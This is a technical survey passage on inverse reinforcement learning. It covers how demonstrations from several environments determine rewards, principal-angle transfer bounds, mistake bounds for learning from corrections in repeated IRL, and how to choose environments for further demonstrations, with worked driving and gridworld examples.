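The rank test gives the same result whether the correlation in the second town is 0.98 or −0.99. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly this can turn out, using an example with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in the "rich" state and 0 in the "poor" state, and the discount factor is 0.9.

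In the first environment, the demonstrator lands in the poor state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one of the two actions in the poor state raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is small. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero.

Suppose an algorithm returns the true reward with its sign reversed, so that the rich state is worth −1. In the first environment, no action makes any difference, so the demonstrator chooses at random under either reward, and the wrong reward fits the behaviour as well as the true one. In the second environment, with β = 0.01, the demonstrator avoids the slightly worse action 50.2% of the time, whereas the wrong reward implies 49.8%. Separating the two rewards by two standard errors would take about 50,000 recorded choices in the poor state.

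The third environment is where the mistake becomes expensive. There, one action in the poor state keeps the agent in it, the other leads to the rich state, and an agent that reaches the rich state stays for good. A policy trained on the wrong reward stays in the poor state about 96% of the time at each step. On average it loses about 4.81 units of discounted reward, out of roughly 16 that the right policy would collect (both figures include the bonus for randomness). (The paper's formula for this environment puts the choice in the rich state instead. That version would give a loss of only about 1.1, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

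The example also shows that a second environment can have very different transition probabilities without being useful. When β is zero, the demonstrator still moves to the poor state with probability 0.75 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. But actions don't affect the next state in either environment, so exactly the same reward changes go undetected in both.

### The angle between two environments

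Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test with a measure of how much the environments differ. The potential shaping terms of an environment form a subspace of the space of all rewards, and this subspace has one dimension per state. With two environments, a reward change that lies in both subspaces can't be detected, and one that lies close to both is hard to detect.

Principal angles measure how close two subspaces come to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between unit vectors at right angles to those already chosen. Repeating this step gives as many angles as there are states, in increasing order.

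The first angle between two environments is always zero, because a constant reward is a shaping term in both. The second angle is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test, and it is small when some non-constant reward change is nearly a shaping term in both. In the example with β = 0.01, this angle is about 0.4 degrees.

For each environment, the researcher stacks the matrices I − γT for all actions, as in the rank test, and finds an orthonormal basis for the column space. Multiplying the transpose of one basis by the other gives a matrix whose singular values are the cosines of the angles. Equivalently, the researcher can place the two bases side by side and find the second smallest singular value of the combined matrix, which is √2·sin(θ₂/2), where θ₂ is the second angle. The rank test checks whether this value is zero, and the angle measures how far it is from zero.

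When the researcher has only estimates of the transition probabilities, small errors can make a failing pair of environments appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues give a tolerance for this. Suppose every estimated transition matrix is within δ of the true one in spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the error matrix can stretch a vector. The researcher builds the matrix for the rank test from the estimates and finds its second smallest singular value. (The paper calls it an eigenvalue, but the matrix is not square.) The true environments pass the rank test if this value is greater than

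δ·√(2|A|)·max(γ₁, γ₂),

where |A| is the number of actions and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors. With four actions and discount factors of 0.9, the singular value has to be at least about 2.5 times the error in the dynamics. If it is smaller, the check is inconclusive, and the researcher needs better estimates of the dynamics or a more different environment.

Rolland and colleagues also bound δ using the number of samples behind the estimates. The bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, but it is too loose for planning. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions, it requires about 450 million samples to guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. Re-estimating the matrices from resampled data and measuring how much they change would give a more realistic value for δ.

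The recovered reward is also less sensitive to estimation errors when the smallest nonzero singular value is well above the tolerance. In the linear equations that recover the reward from two policies, errors in the estimated log-probabilities of actions can grow by a factor of one over that singular value. A pair of environments that barely passes the test can therefore magnify ordinary sampling noise.

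### From the angle to a guarantee

Suppose an algorithm finds a reward under which the demonstrators in both environments are nearly optimal, each losing at most ε̂. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a policy trained on that reward then loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [η·σ·sin²(θ₂/2)]

under the true reward, in any environment with the same states and actions. The constants η and σ depend on the demonstrator's randomness and on the size of the problem.

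The proof first shows that if a demonstrator loses at most ε̂ under the learned reward, then the learned and true rewards differ by at most √(2ε̂/σ), apart from any shaping term of that environment. The constant σ is small when the demonstrator takes some actions very rarely. The bound is then loose, because the behaviour gives little evidence of how good those actions are.

If the true reward is a point on a page, the shaping terms of the first environment can be drawn as a line through it. Demonstrations in that environment keep the learned reward within a distance r of the line but do not restrict where along the line it lies, so the possible rewards form a strip. The second environment gives another strip, around a line that crosses the first at the angle θ₂. The learned reward must lie in both strips, and their overlap is a rhombus. Its farthest corner is r/sin(θ₂/2) from the true reward,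 on the line that bisects the angle. As the two lines get closer to parallel, the rhombus becomes longer and thinner.

Finally, the loss in a new environment is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η, which is why the sine is squared. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) is 2 when θ₂ is 90 degrees, about 15 at 30 degrees, about 130 at 10 degrees and about 13,000 at one degree. For small angles, halving the angle makes the guarantee four times weaker. In the two-state example, the factor is close to 100,000.

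The same factor magnifies the error from demonstrators' systematic mistakes. If their behaviour is slightly suboptimal under the true reward, the suboptimality adds to ε̂, and a small angle magnifies it along with the sampling error. More demonstrations reduce only the sampling error.

For more than two environments, the guarantee uses only the pair with the largest second angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that this may make it loose. Three environments can jointly determine a reward that no two of them determine, and in that case the formula gives no guarantee.

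A researcher with only one environment can still expect the reward to transfer to similar ones. In that case the loss in a new environment is at most

(2/η)·max{2ε̂/σ, D²·sin²(θ_max)},

where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards under consideration. More demonstrations shrink the first term, but the second depends only on the environments. Once the first term is the smaller of the two, further recording does not improve the guarantee.

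The two results depend on different angles. The smallest angle after the first matters when comparing two training environments, because they should differ in every direction except the constant. For a new environment, the largest angle matters, because the new environment should resemble the training environment in every direction.

The sine of the largest angle is at most γ/(1 − γ)·√(|S|/|A|) times the spectral norm of the difference between the transition matrices. For a grid of 100 cells with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 45. The bound is then below 1, and so informative, only if the norm is less than about 0.02, so it is better to compute the angle directly.

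### The windy gridworld and the size of the constants

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the second principal angle in a six-by-six grid with four moves, where wind of strength β pushes the agent one extra step with probability β. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. The angle grew as β increased through 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

For each strength, the algorithm received 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million 100-step demonstrations from each demonstrator. The experiment used ten true rewards, each with values of +1 or −1 on ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. The learned reward then had to produce good behaviour in two new environments. One had a full-strength south wind, and the other had no wind but assigned actions to different directions. For example, the action for "right" moved the agent down.

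The learned reward was closer to the true one with more demonstrations and a larger angle. Transfer to both new environments also improved as the angle grew, more so when the actions were reassigned. With a small angle, the learned reward depended heavily on the random reward the algorithm started from. This dependence is a useful warning sign because it can be checked without new data, by refitting from a different starting reward.

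The experiment supports the trend the theory predicts more than its exact form. It used one pair of wind directions and four angles, and changing the wind strength also changes how random the transitions are. It also used a very large number of demonstrations for such a small grid. The paper acknowledges this high sample complexity and attributes it to overfitting. The unrestricted reward has 144 unknowns, and a reward with fewer would reduce the overfitting.

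The constants in the guarantee are far too large to use for planning. For the usual entropy-regularised demonstrator, the ratio of ε to ε̂ contains the term exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward, H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, and τ controls how randomly the demonstrator acts. In the two-state example, the full formula gives a ratio of about 2 × 10¹⁸, even with the most favourable angle of 90 degrees. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 in a new environment, the demonstrators would have to be optimal under the learned reward to within about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

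The guarantee has to cover the worst reward and the worst new environment, so this result does not mean that transfer is hopeless. Much of the ratio comes from the possibility that the demonstrator almost never takes some action. A different model of randomness, based on Tsallis entropy, makes rare actions less rare and removes the exponential term, which lowers the ratio in the same example to about 2 × 10¹². Researchers can therefore use the angle to compare candidate pairs of environments, but not to decide how many demonstrations to collect.

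### What to compute for a linear reward

The angle results apply to unrestricted rewards, which have a separate unknown for every state and action. With a linear reward, the angle can be zero even when the weights are well determined. If the state includes a variable that the demonstrator cannot influence, such as the weather, the second angle is zero for every pair of environments and the guarantee is infinite. The investment model of Rolland and colleagues has such a variable, yet its three feature weights pass the rank test.

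For a linear reward, the quantity to compute is the smallest eigenvalue of the summed information matrix. The geometry of the two strips applies here too. Suppose there are two features and two towns, and each trip in a town supplies one unit of information about one direction and none about the perpendicular direction. If the two towns' uninformative directions meet at an angle θ, one trip in each town supplies 2·sin²(θ/2) units along the weakest combined direction. The same factor appears in the guarantee, but here it applies to the weights the researcher wants, without the enormous constants.

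The researcher has to add the matrices before finding the smallest eigenvalue. For one trip, that eigenvalue is 0.01 both in the first town and in a town with a correlation of −0.99, so each town looks poor on its own, but together they determine both weights well. Adding the matrices also works for any number of environments. If there are three features and each of three towns reveals only one weight, a different one in each town, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum stays at zero until the third town is added.

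A new environment can change which direction is weakest, so the researcher has to recompute the eigenvector after each planned change. For example, if the researcher keeps moving trips to the town with a correlation of −0.99, the difference between the weights is the weaker direction until half the trips have moved, and the sum is the weaker direction after that.

When the researcher knows where the learned reward will be used, the expected loss from the first table is a better criterion than the smallest eigenvalue. A poorly determined combination of weights adds little to the expected loss if it hardly matters in the new environment, and the expected loss does not depend on the units of the features. The smallest eigenvalue is the natural choice when the reward might be used anywhere.

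Neither number helps with a direction that no training environment reveals. For a linear reward, Villin and colleagues bound the loss in an environment outside the training set by two terms. One falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other depends on how much behaviour in the new environment responds to weight changes that cannot be detected in any training environment, and more demonstrations from those environments do not reduce it. The researcher should therefore check, before computing expected losses, that every direction with information in the new environment also has some in the sum.

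### How fast the error falls

Once the environments are fixed, more demonstrations reduce the error. In the 2024 analysis of two environments, the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to 1/ε̂², where ε̂ is the demonstrators' apparent loss, so making that loss ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. With the constants in the proof, two environments with 36 cells and four actions require about 250,000 demonstrations per environment to reach a loss of 0.1 with 95% confidence.

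Linear rewards allow a much better rate. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that with n demonstrations from one fixed environment, the squared error in the weights, weighted by the information matrix, is with high probability at most a constant times

d*·log(1/δ)/n,

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². Here δ is the probability that the bound fails. Ten times the data now makes the squared error about ten times smaller. The result requires n to pass the threshold described earlier. A second version of the theorem removes the threshold but has larger constants.

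The effective dimension d* is the trace of the product of the covariance of the demonstrator's trajectory features and the inverse of the information matrix. It equals the number of features if transitions are deterministic and the model of the demonstrator is right. Randomness in the transitions makes it larger, especially in weak directions. In the driving example, a variance of 0.01 from this randomness along the difference between the weights raises d* from 2 to 3, but the same variance along their sum would hardly change it.

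Collinearity remains a problem even with the faster rate, because the weighting hides errors in weak directions. The faster rate applies equally at correlations of zero and 0.99, but the unweighted error starts much higher at 0.99.

The angle results assume that the demonstrator visits every state, but the theorem does not. It also holds when no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behavior exactly, but the error it describes is then relative to the best-fitting weights, which may not be the ones the researcher hopes to learn.

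Villin and colleagues extend this kind of bound to demonstrations from several environments by summing the environments' information matrices. Their bound applies once the smallest eigenvalue of the sum passes a threshold that grows with the fourth power of trajectory length. For two weights, ten-step trips and features of at most one unit per step, the threshold is more than ten million. The 100 trips in the first table supplied at most about 21 along the weak direction. Villin and colleagues describe the requirement as conservative, and their method worked well in simulations with 100 demonstrations.

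The finite-sample theory therefore shows which quantity matters and how fast errors shrink, but its constants do not give a usable number of trips. Researchers can better estimate that number with the large-sample formula behind the first table, provided they check it by simulating drivers with known weights and then estimating those weights.

### An assumption in place of a second environment

A researcher who can record in only one environment might try to remove the ambiguity by assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average reward in each state under a chosen policy, for example by assuming that giving no treatment is always worth zero. One environment is then enough to determine the rest of the reward, and they can bound the error when they transfer the reward to a given target environment.

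Hao and colleagues' bound on the squared error in the target's action values shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data from each environment. The bound also requires the source data to cover the situations that the best policy would meet in the target. They compare the usual approach, which estimates the reward first and then solves the target problem, with a method that solves both together so that imperfect fitting in the source environment affects the target less.

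The methods were tested on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. With the smallest source data set, 2,500 episodes of 20 steps, the joint method lowered the squared error in the target's action values from 5.4 to 3.2. Behaviour improved much less, with regret falling from 0.171 to 0.168. A variant of the joint method reached the same regret even though its squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the usual approach. A less accurate reward can therefore produce slightly better behaviour in a particular target if its errors have little effect there.

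These experiments assume that the convention is true, so they do not show what happens when it is wrong. In the driving example, suppose the researcher assumes a value for the weight on clearance instead of estimating it. With the same 100 trips in the first town, the standard error of the weight on time then falls from 0.71 to 0.10. But if the assumed value is too high by 0.5, the estimated weight on time will be too low by about 0.495, and the small standard error does not reflect this error. Ten trips in a town where the features are uncorrelated would provide some evidence of an error that size, but only weak evidence, since the standard error along the weak direction is still 0.30.

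## Learning from repeated tasks and corrections

An agent can also start work before anyone knows the weights, if a person corrects it when it behaves badly. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove an upper limit on the number of corrections that holds for any sequence of tasks, including one in which time saved and clearance always rise and fall together.

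The reward has two parts. The personal reward θ is unknown and stays the same in every task, while the task reward R is known and can change. For an autonomous car, θ might cover courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, and R might reward completing a parallel parking manoeuvre. In each task the agent proposes a policy. It makes a mistake if this policy falls short of the best one under θ + R by more than a tolerance ε. The person then demonstrates the best policy, and otherwise does nothing. The person has to notice that the shortfall exceeds ε but does not have to measure it. In this model, the person's demonstrations are optimal, without the randomness of the driver in earlier examples.

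With a linear reward, θ is a list of d weights, each between −1 and 1. Amin and colleagues scale the features so that the absolute values of any policy's average features sum to at most one.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every set of weights it has not ruled out. It starts with the smallest ellipsoid around the cube of possible weights, which is a ball of radius √d. The centre c is the current estimate, and the agent proposes the best policy under c + R. (The paper's pseudocode omits R at this step, but the proof needs it.)

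After a mistake, let x be the average features of the agent's policy and x* those of the person's. Two inequalities follow:

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε, because the agent's policy fell short by more than ε, and

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the agent's policy was the best one under c + R.

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the task reward and leaves

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The true weights therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half of the ellipsoid and finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half. The centre of this new ellipsoid is the next estimate.

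For example, suppose a driver's weights are 0.2 for time and 0.8 for clearance, with ε = 0.1. The ring road has 0.5 units more of each feature than the centre of town, and a known errand in the centre is worth 0.2. The agent starts with both weights at zero, so it counts only the errand and drives through the centre. The ring road's features are worth 0.5 more to the driver than the centre's, so after subtracting the errand's 0.2, the agent has fallen short by 0.3, which is more than ε. The correction rules out every pair of weights with a negative sum. An ellipse centred on weights of 0.33 and 0.33 then replaces the starting circle, which had a radius of 1.41. The ellipse has 23% less area than the circle and extends 0.94 from its centre in the direction of the sum.

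Each cut in d dimensions multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), a standard result. With ten features, each mistake reduces the volume by at least 4.4%.

The volume cannot shrink forever, because the cuts never remove weights very close to the true ones. Any weights θ′ that a cut removes satisfy (θ′ − c)·(x* − x) < 0. Subtracting this from the previous inequality gives

ε < (θ − θ′)·(x* − x) ≤ 2·maxᵢ|θᵢ − θ′ᵢ|.

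The factor of 2 appears because the absolute values in x and in x* each sum to at most one. So the algorithm removes only weights that differ from the true ones by more than ε/2 in some coordinate. The part of the original cube within ε/2 of the true weights always remains, and it contains a ball of radius ε/4 even if the true weights are at a corner of the cube.

The volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the logarithm of the volume can fall by at most d·ln(√d) − d·ln(ε/4) = d·ln(4√d/ε). Each mistake uses up at least 1/(2(d+1)) of this, and the number of mistakes is therefore at most

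2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε).

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065, but this figure depends on how the features are scaled. If each of the ten features ranges from −1 to 1, the researcher has to divide them by ten, so a tolerance of 0.1 on the original scale becomes 0.01 and the limit rises to about 1,571.

Amin and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, any algorithm must make at least a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε). Their proof draws each weight at random and has the agent choose between one unit of a single feature and nothing. The task reward is set so that, given everything revealed so far, either option is equally likely to be better. Any agent therefore chooses wrongly about half the time, and each answer only halves the range of possible values for one weight. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof guarantees an average of at least five mistakes,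 far below 1,065.

### Few corrections do not mean correct weights

If the driver's agent chooses between the same two routes every morning, with a different errand each time, every correction involves the same difference in features. Every cut is therefore perpendicular to the sum of the weights, and each one reduces the ellipse's width along the sum to 2/3 of what it was. After at most six mistakes, the agent's error in comparing these routes is below 0.1, and it never needs another correction on them.

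By then, the estimated weights are equal and lie between 0.41 and 0.59, but the true weights are 0.2 and 0.8. None of the corrections has provided information about the difference between the weights. The ellipse has become wider in that direction, from 1.41 to as much as 3.35 on each side of the centre, because the smallest ellipse that encloses half of another ellipse is longer than the original parallel to the cut.

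This can happen even when the features are not perfectly collinear. If the ring road were better by 0.5 units of time and 0.49 units of clearance, shifting 0.3 from one weight to the other would change the comparison by only 0.003. The wrong split would never cause a shortfall above 0.1 for the driver to see.

The error appears when the agent reaches a town where the features are no longer correlated. One street there saves 0.5 units of time but passes a school, while a slow lane has 0.5 units more clearance. The street also earns a known punctuality bonus of 0.1. Because the agent weights the two features equally, the bonus leads it to choose the street and drive past the school. The lane is worth 0.4 to the driver and the street only 0.2, so the shortfall is twice the tolerance. This error is still within the limit on mistakes, which is 48 for two features, because the agent has made at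 most six.

The limit therefore caps the number of mistakes but doesn't determine when they occur. An agent may go a year without corrections only because that year's tasks resembled earlier ones. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could produce another mistake, every weight is within ε of its true value. But an agent that cannot choose its tasks cannot test this condition. A researcher can at least record x* − x for every correction. If these differences have almost no component along the weakly determined direction, the corrections have not addressed the collinearity, however many there were.

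### Corrections from single trajectories

People rarely demonstrate a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues give a second version of the algorithm in which the person demonstrates one trajectory at a time and the agent also follows its policy only once. Luck affects the total reward of a single trajectory, so the person judges individual actions instead. An action counts as a mistake if its expected reward, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, is more than ε below that of the best available action.

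The person then takes over from the state where the mistake occurred. Restarting from the beginning would be less useful, because the person might never reach that state. It could also produce a misleading comparison, since people step in only after a visible error, and the agent's trajectory may still have a higher total reward than the person's new one.

Because one trajectory is a noisy sample of the person's behaviour, the algorithm averages a batch of corrections before each cut. The limit on mistakes now grows roughly as d²/ε², whereas the original limit grew only with the logarithm of 1/ε. For ten unknowns, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives batches of 34 corrections, but the inequality in its proof requires about 313,000, so the printed constant is probably wrong. With the larger batches, the limit is about 400 million mistakes. This result shows that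 single trajectories are sufficient in principle, but the limit is too large to be useful for planning.

### When the agent chooses the tasks

Amin and colleagues show that an agent that can choose any task can quickly learn the whole reward when each state's reward is a separate unknown. They fix the reward of one reference state at zero, since adding the same constant to every state's reward doesn't change behaviour. In every other state, the person can either stay there forever or move permanently to the reference state.

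If the person stays in a state, the state's personal reward and task reward sum to at least zero, and if the person leaves, they sum to at most zero. The agent then runs a binary search, changing each state's task reward to test the midpoint of the remaining range for its personal reward. Each demonstration covers every state, so the number needed to find the personal rewards to within ε is proportional to log(1/ε) and does not depend on the number of states. Four demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.1.

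Collinearity is not an obstacle here because the person makes a separate choice in each state. But researchers cannot rebuild a town so that a driver on any street must either stay there permanently or leave for one fixed place. An earlier version of the argument changes the transition dynamics instead of the task rewards, which is no easier to do in a real town. The person also has to choose in every state, including states they would never normally visit.

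Binary search also depends on perfect answers. As it narrows the range, the two options become almost equally good, and a real person chooses between them almost at random. When the entropy-regularised driver chooses between one unit of a feature and nothing, each choice provides at most 0.25 units of Fisher information about the feature's weight, so estimating that weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes at least 400 choices.

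### One environment with adjustable task rewards

A more realistic agent cannot change the town but can change the driver's task, for example by adding a payment for a particular errand. Whether this is enough to determine the weights depends on which routes are available in the town.

Amin and colleagues define spread(X) to measure how much the K available policies differ in the direction where they differ least. The matrix X holds the policies' average features, with one column per policy and one row for each of the d features. Spread(X) is the d-th largest singular value of X after subtracting each row's mean from that row. It is zero if some combination of features has the same average for every policy.

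Their theorem says that if spread(X) is above zero, some sequence of task rewards, of length proportional to d²·log(d/ε), brings every estimated weight to within

ε·√((K − 1)/2) / spread(X)

of the truth. The proof sets the task reward to −c, which makes every policy equally good under the agent's estimate. If the estimate is wrong by more than this amount, two of the policies must differ in true value by more than ε, and choosing the worst policy is then a mistake. The limit on mistakes ensures that this cannot go on for long. But the theorem requires the agent to break ties in favour of the worst policy each time, and the agent does not know which one that is. An agent that breaks ties at random would need more rounds.

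In a town with four routes, the routes' time saved and clearance, measured from the average route, are (0.5, 0.5), (−0.5, −0.5), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The matrix with these rows has two singular values, both equal to 1. With ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees each weight to within 0.12.

Now replace the last two routes with (0.005, −0.005) and (−0.005, 0.005). The correlation between the features over the four routes rises from zero to 0.9998, and spread(X) falls to 0.01. The guarantee becomes 100 times looser, at 12.2, which says nothing about weights that lie between −1 and 1. (At a correlation of 0.99, it would be about 14 times looser.)

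Lowering the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 restores the original guarantee. The limit on mistakes rises only from 48 to 104, because it depends on the logarithm of the tolerance, but the driver must now notice shortfalls of 0.001. A driver who always chooses optimally could do this, but one who chooses with some randomness would need about 10,000 times as many choices to reveal the difference between the weights, because information grows with the square of the difference in features.

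The formula's apparent penalty for towns with many routes is mostly a matter of scale. Dividing spread(X)² by K gives λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix for a driver who takes each route equally often. The guaranteed error is at most ε/√(2λ), whatever K is. The theorem also holds for any subset of the routes, so the researcher can pick a few that differ in every direction and ignore the rest.

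### Later bounds on mistakes and total loss

Online inverse linear optimisation is almost the same problem. In each round, the agent recommends an action from a menu and then sees which one an expert chose. The usual measure is the total reward lost over all rounds, including losses from small errors.

For several years, the best practical bounds on total loss grew slowly with the number of rounds T. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Gollapudi and colleagues that also cuts away impossible weights, but uses the centroid of the remaining region. Its total loss is at most of order d·ln T. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, removed the dependence on T for menus with a special discrete structure and left the general case open.

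Several papers settled the general case later the same year. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, limit the total loss to order d with a fast algorithm. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reduces this to order √d, the lowest possible, but the method is randomised and not proven to run in polynomial time. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, keep the loss below 13√d with a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm.

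Cai et al. and Gupta et al. replace the ellipsoid with a single estimate and move it towards the expert's choice after each correction. They use a matrix to record which directions past corrections have covered, and take shorter steps in those directions. Gupta et al. delete a record once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the record was made, which accounts for the improvement from d to √d.

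Neither algorithm solves the collinearity problem. The estimate starts at zero, and every step is a combination of the feature differences seen so far. If no correction involves the difference between two weights, the estimated difference stays at zero. As Cai and colleagues point out, an agent can recommend about as well as the expert without identifying the expert's objective.

Another approach studies questions with many correct answers, such as those used to train language models. The learner sees one correct answer to each question but not whether its own answer was also correct. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximum likelihood can fail here if the researcher can restrict the possible rewards but not how the demonstrator picks among equally good answers. The method it proposes needs a number of demonstrations proportional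 to the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) extends this kind of result to continuous weights.

A version of the voting method with one fixed tolerance fits repeated IRL well. With ten features and ε = 0.1, the researcher lists candidate reward weights on a grid with 40 values per feature and gives every candidate an equal share of the vote. A policy is acceptable under a candidate if it is within 0.05 of the best policy under that candidate's weights. The agent proposes the policy that is acceptable under candidates with the largest total share. After a mistake, the algorithm deletes every candidate under which the person's policy is unacceptable, and doubles the share of those under which the person's policy is acceptable but the agent's is not.

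The total vote never grows, because the agent's policy had at least as much approval as the person's. The candidate nearest the true weights is never eliminated, and its vote doubles at every mistake. That vote starts at 1/40¹⁰ and cannot exceed one, so the agent can make at most 53 mistakes (10·log₂40, rounded down). The drawback is the number of candidates, 40¹⁰ or about 10¹⁶.

To make these results comparable with those of Amin and colleagues, the table shows Gupta and colleagues' limit on total loss divided by ε. This gives a limit on the number of mistakes, because each mistake adds more than ε to the total loss.

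| Limit on the number of mistakes | 10 features, ε = 0.1 | 10 features, ε = 0.01 | 100 features, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, Amin and colleagues | 1,065 | 1,571 | about 121,000 |
| Moving estimate, Gupta and colleagues | 1,275 | 12,750 | 12,750 |
| Vote, Dewasurendra | 53 | 86 | 532 |
| Unavoidable for any method, Amin and colleagues | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |

The vote comes within a constant factor of the unavoidable number of mistakes, so most of the ellipsoid algorithm's limit comes from the method and its analysis rather than the difficulty of the problem. Of the practical methods, the moving estimate is better when there are many features, and the ellipsoid algorithm is better when the tolerance is small. If the features are whole numbers, such as counts of turns and traffic lights, *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) gives conditions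 under which the total number of mistakes is finite, even counting those smaller than the tolerance.

Real corrections are not always optimal. Cai and colleagues only require each correction to be at least as good as the agent's proposal, and they bound the agent's loss relative to what the person actually did. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) also allows corrections worse than the agent's proposal. If the person's own choices lose D in total, the agent's loss relative to those choices is at most of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D.

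Dewasurendra used film ratings from ten users to test a version of the vote that tolerates such errors. In each of 256 rounds, the demonstration was the film the user had rated highest among ten, which was often not the best one under a reward model fitted to the ratings. The vote lost an average of 3.53 units of reward per user, compared with 14.82 for the demonstrated choices. The test was easy because the fitted model served as the true reward and the only unknown was an angle that determined the balance between two weights.

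## Choosing environments for the next demonstrations

Changing an environment often takes less time than recording a demonstration. Moving an obstacle in a simulator takes seconds, while each demonstration requires a skilled person's time, so it makes sense to choose each environment carefully. The simplest rules are to choose at random or to take the available environments in turn. Other rules use the demonstrations recorded so far to find the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst, or where there is most left to learn.

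### Ruling out rewards

When the agent in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* chooses its own tasks, it changes the task rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the researcher change the transition dynamics instead. They separate two reasons why behaviour leaves a reward uncertain. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Other rewards fit the behaviour recorded so far but would lead to different behaviour in other environments. New environments can remove only the second kind of uncertainty, which they call experimental unidentifiability.

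If the demonstrator always acts optimally and the researcher sees which action the demonstrator would take in every state, then no alternative to any of those actions is better. Each action therefore gives a linear inequality that the reward must satisfy. The rewards that satisfy every inequality form a region with flat sides, and each new environment can cut a piece off it.

If the researcher can set the transition probabilities freely, a few environments are enough to determine the rewards. The researcher first pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator choose which state in each pair to stay in. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state and about seven more find the worst. In every other state, the demonstrator then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state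 or the worst. The researcher adjusts the odds of each gamble by binary search until staying and gambling are about equally attractive, which gives the state's reward on a scale from zero to one. Seven more environments determine every reward to within 0.01.

In practice, researchers usually have to choose from a fixed list of environments. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for this, which measures remaining uncertainty by the volume of the region of possible rewards. For each environment on the list, the rule calculates how much volume a demonstration there would remove in the worst case, then picks the environment where this amount is largest. If the original volume is scaled to one, then after n·ln(1/ε) environments the greedy rule has removed at least the volume that the best possible strategy could guarantee removing with n environments, minus ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 4.6 times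 as many environments as the best strategy uses.

Volume is a weak measure when there are many unknowns. If a 100-dimensional region shrinks equally in every direction to 1% of its volume, it is still about 95% as wide as before. The rule also relies heavily on the demonstrator behaving optimally, because a single mistake can permanently rule out the true reward.

Amin and Singh tested the rule in a grid of 100 cells, where the researcher could add walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The greedy rule considered only ten random mazes in each round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random rules. An estimate with the correct main reward but zero for the five small ones would have an error of 1, so random choice had barely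 begun to recover the small rewards. The greedy rule took 16 mazes to match the error of random choice after 25. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings Amin and Singh tried.

### When random choice and taking turns are good enough

The benefit of choosing environments depends on how rare the informative ones are. Suppose the researcher can record the driver in ten towns, and each feature has variance one in every town. Time saved and clearance have a correlation of 0.99 in nine towns and zero in the tenth.

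If the researcher cycles through the towns for 100 trips, ten of the trips are in the uncorrelated town. As calculated earlier, this gives 10.9 units of information about the difference between the two weights and a standard error of 0.30. Taking all 100 trips in the uncorrelated town gives 100 units and a standard error of 0.10. Eleven trips there are enough to provide as much information as 100 trips that cycle through the towns.

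If five of the ten towns are uncorrelated, taking turns supplies 50.5 units, which gives a standard error of 0.14, and choosing saves only about half the trips. If all ten towns are equally informative about the same combinations of weights, choosing saves nothing.

On average, random choice gives the same information as taking turns, but it is less reliable with few demonstrations. With ten random trips, the researcher has a 35% chance of missing the one uncorrelated town. Taking turns is just as easy and guarantees one trip there.

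The researcher does not know in advance exactly which towns are informative, because the information in a trip depends on the driver's weights. The more elaborate rules use the current estimate of the weights to predict which towns will be informative.

### Choosing where the estimate is likely to do worst

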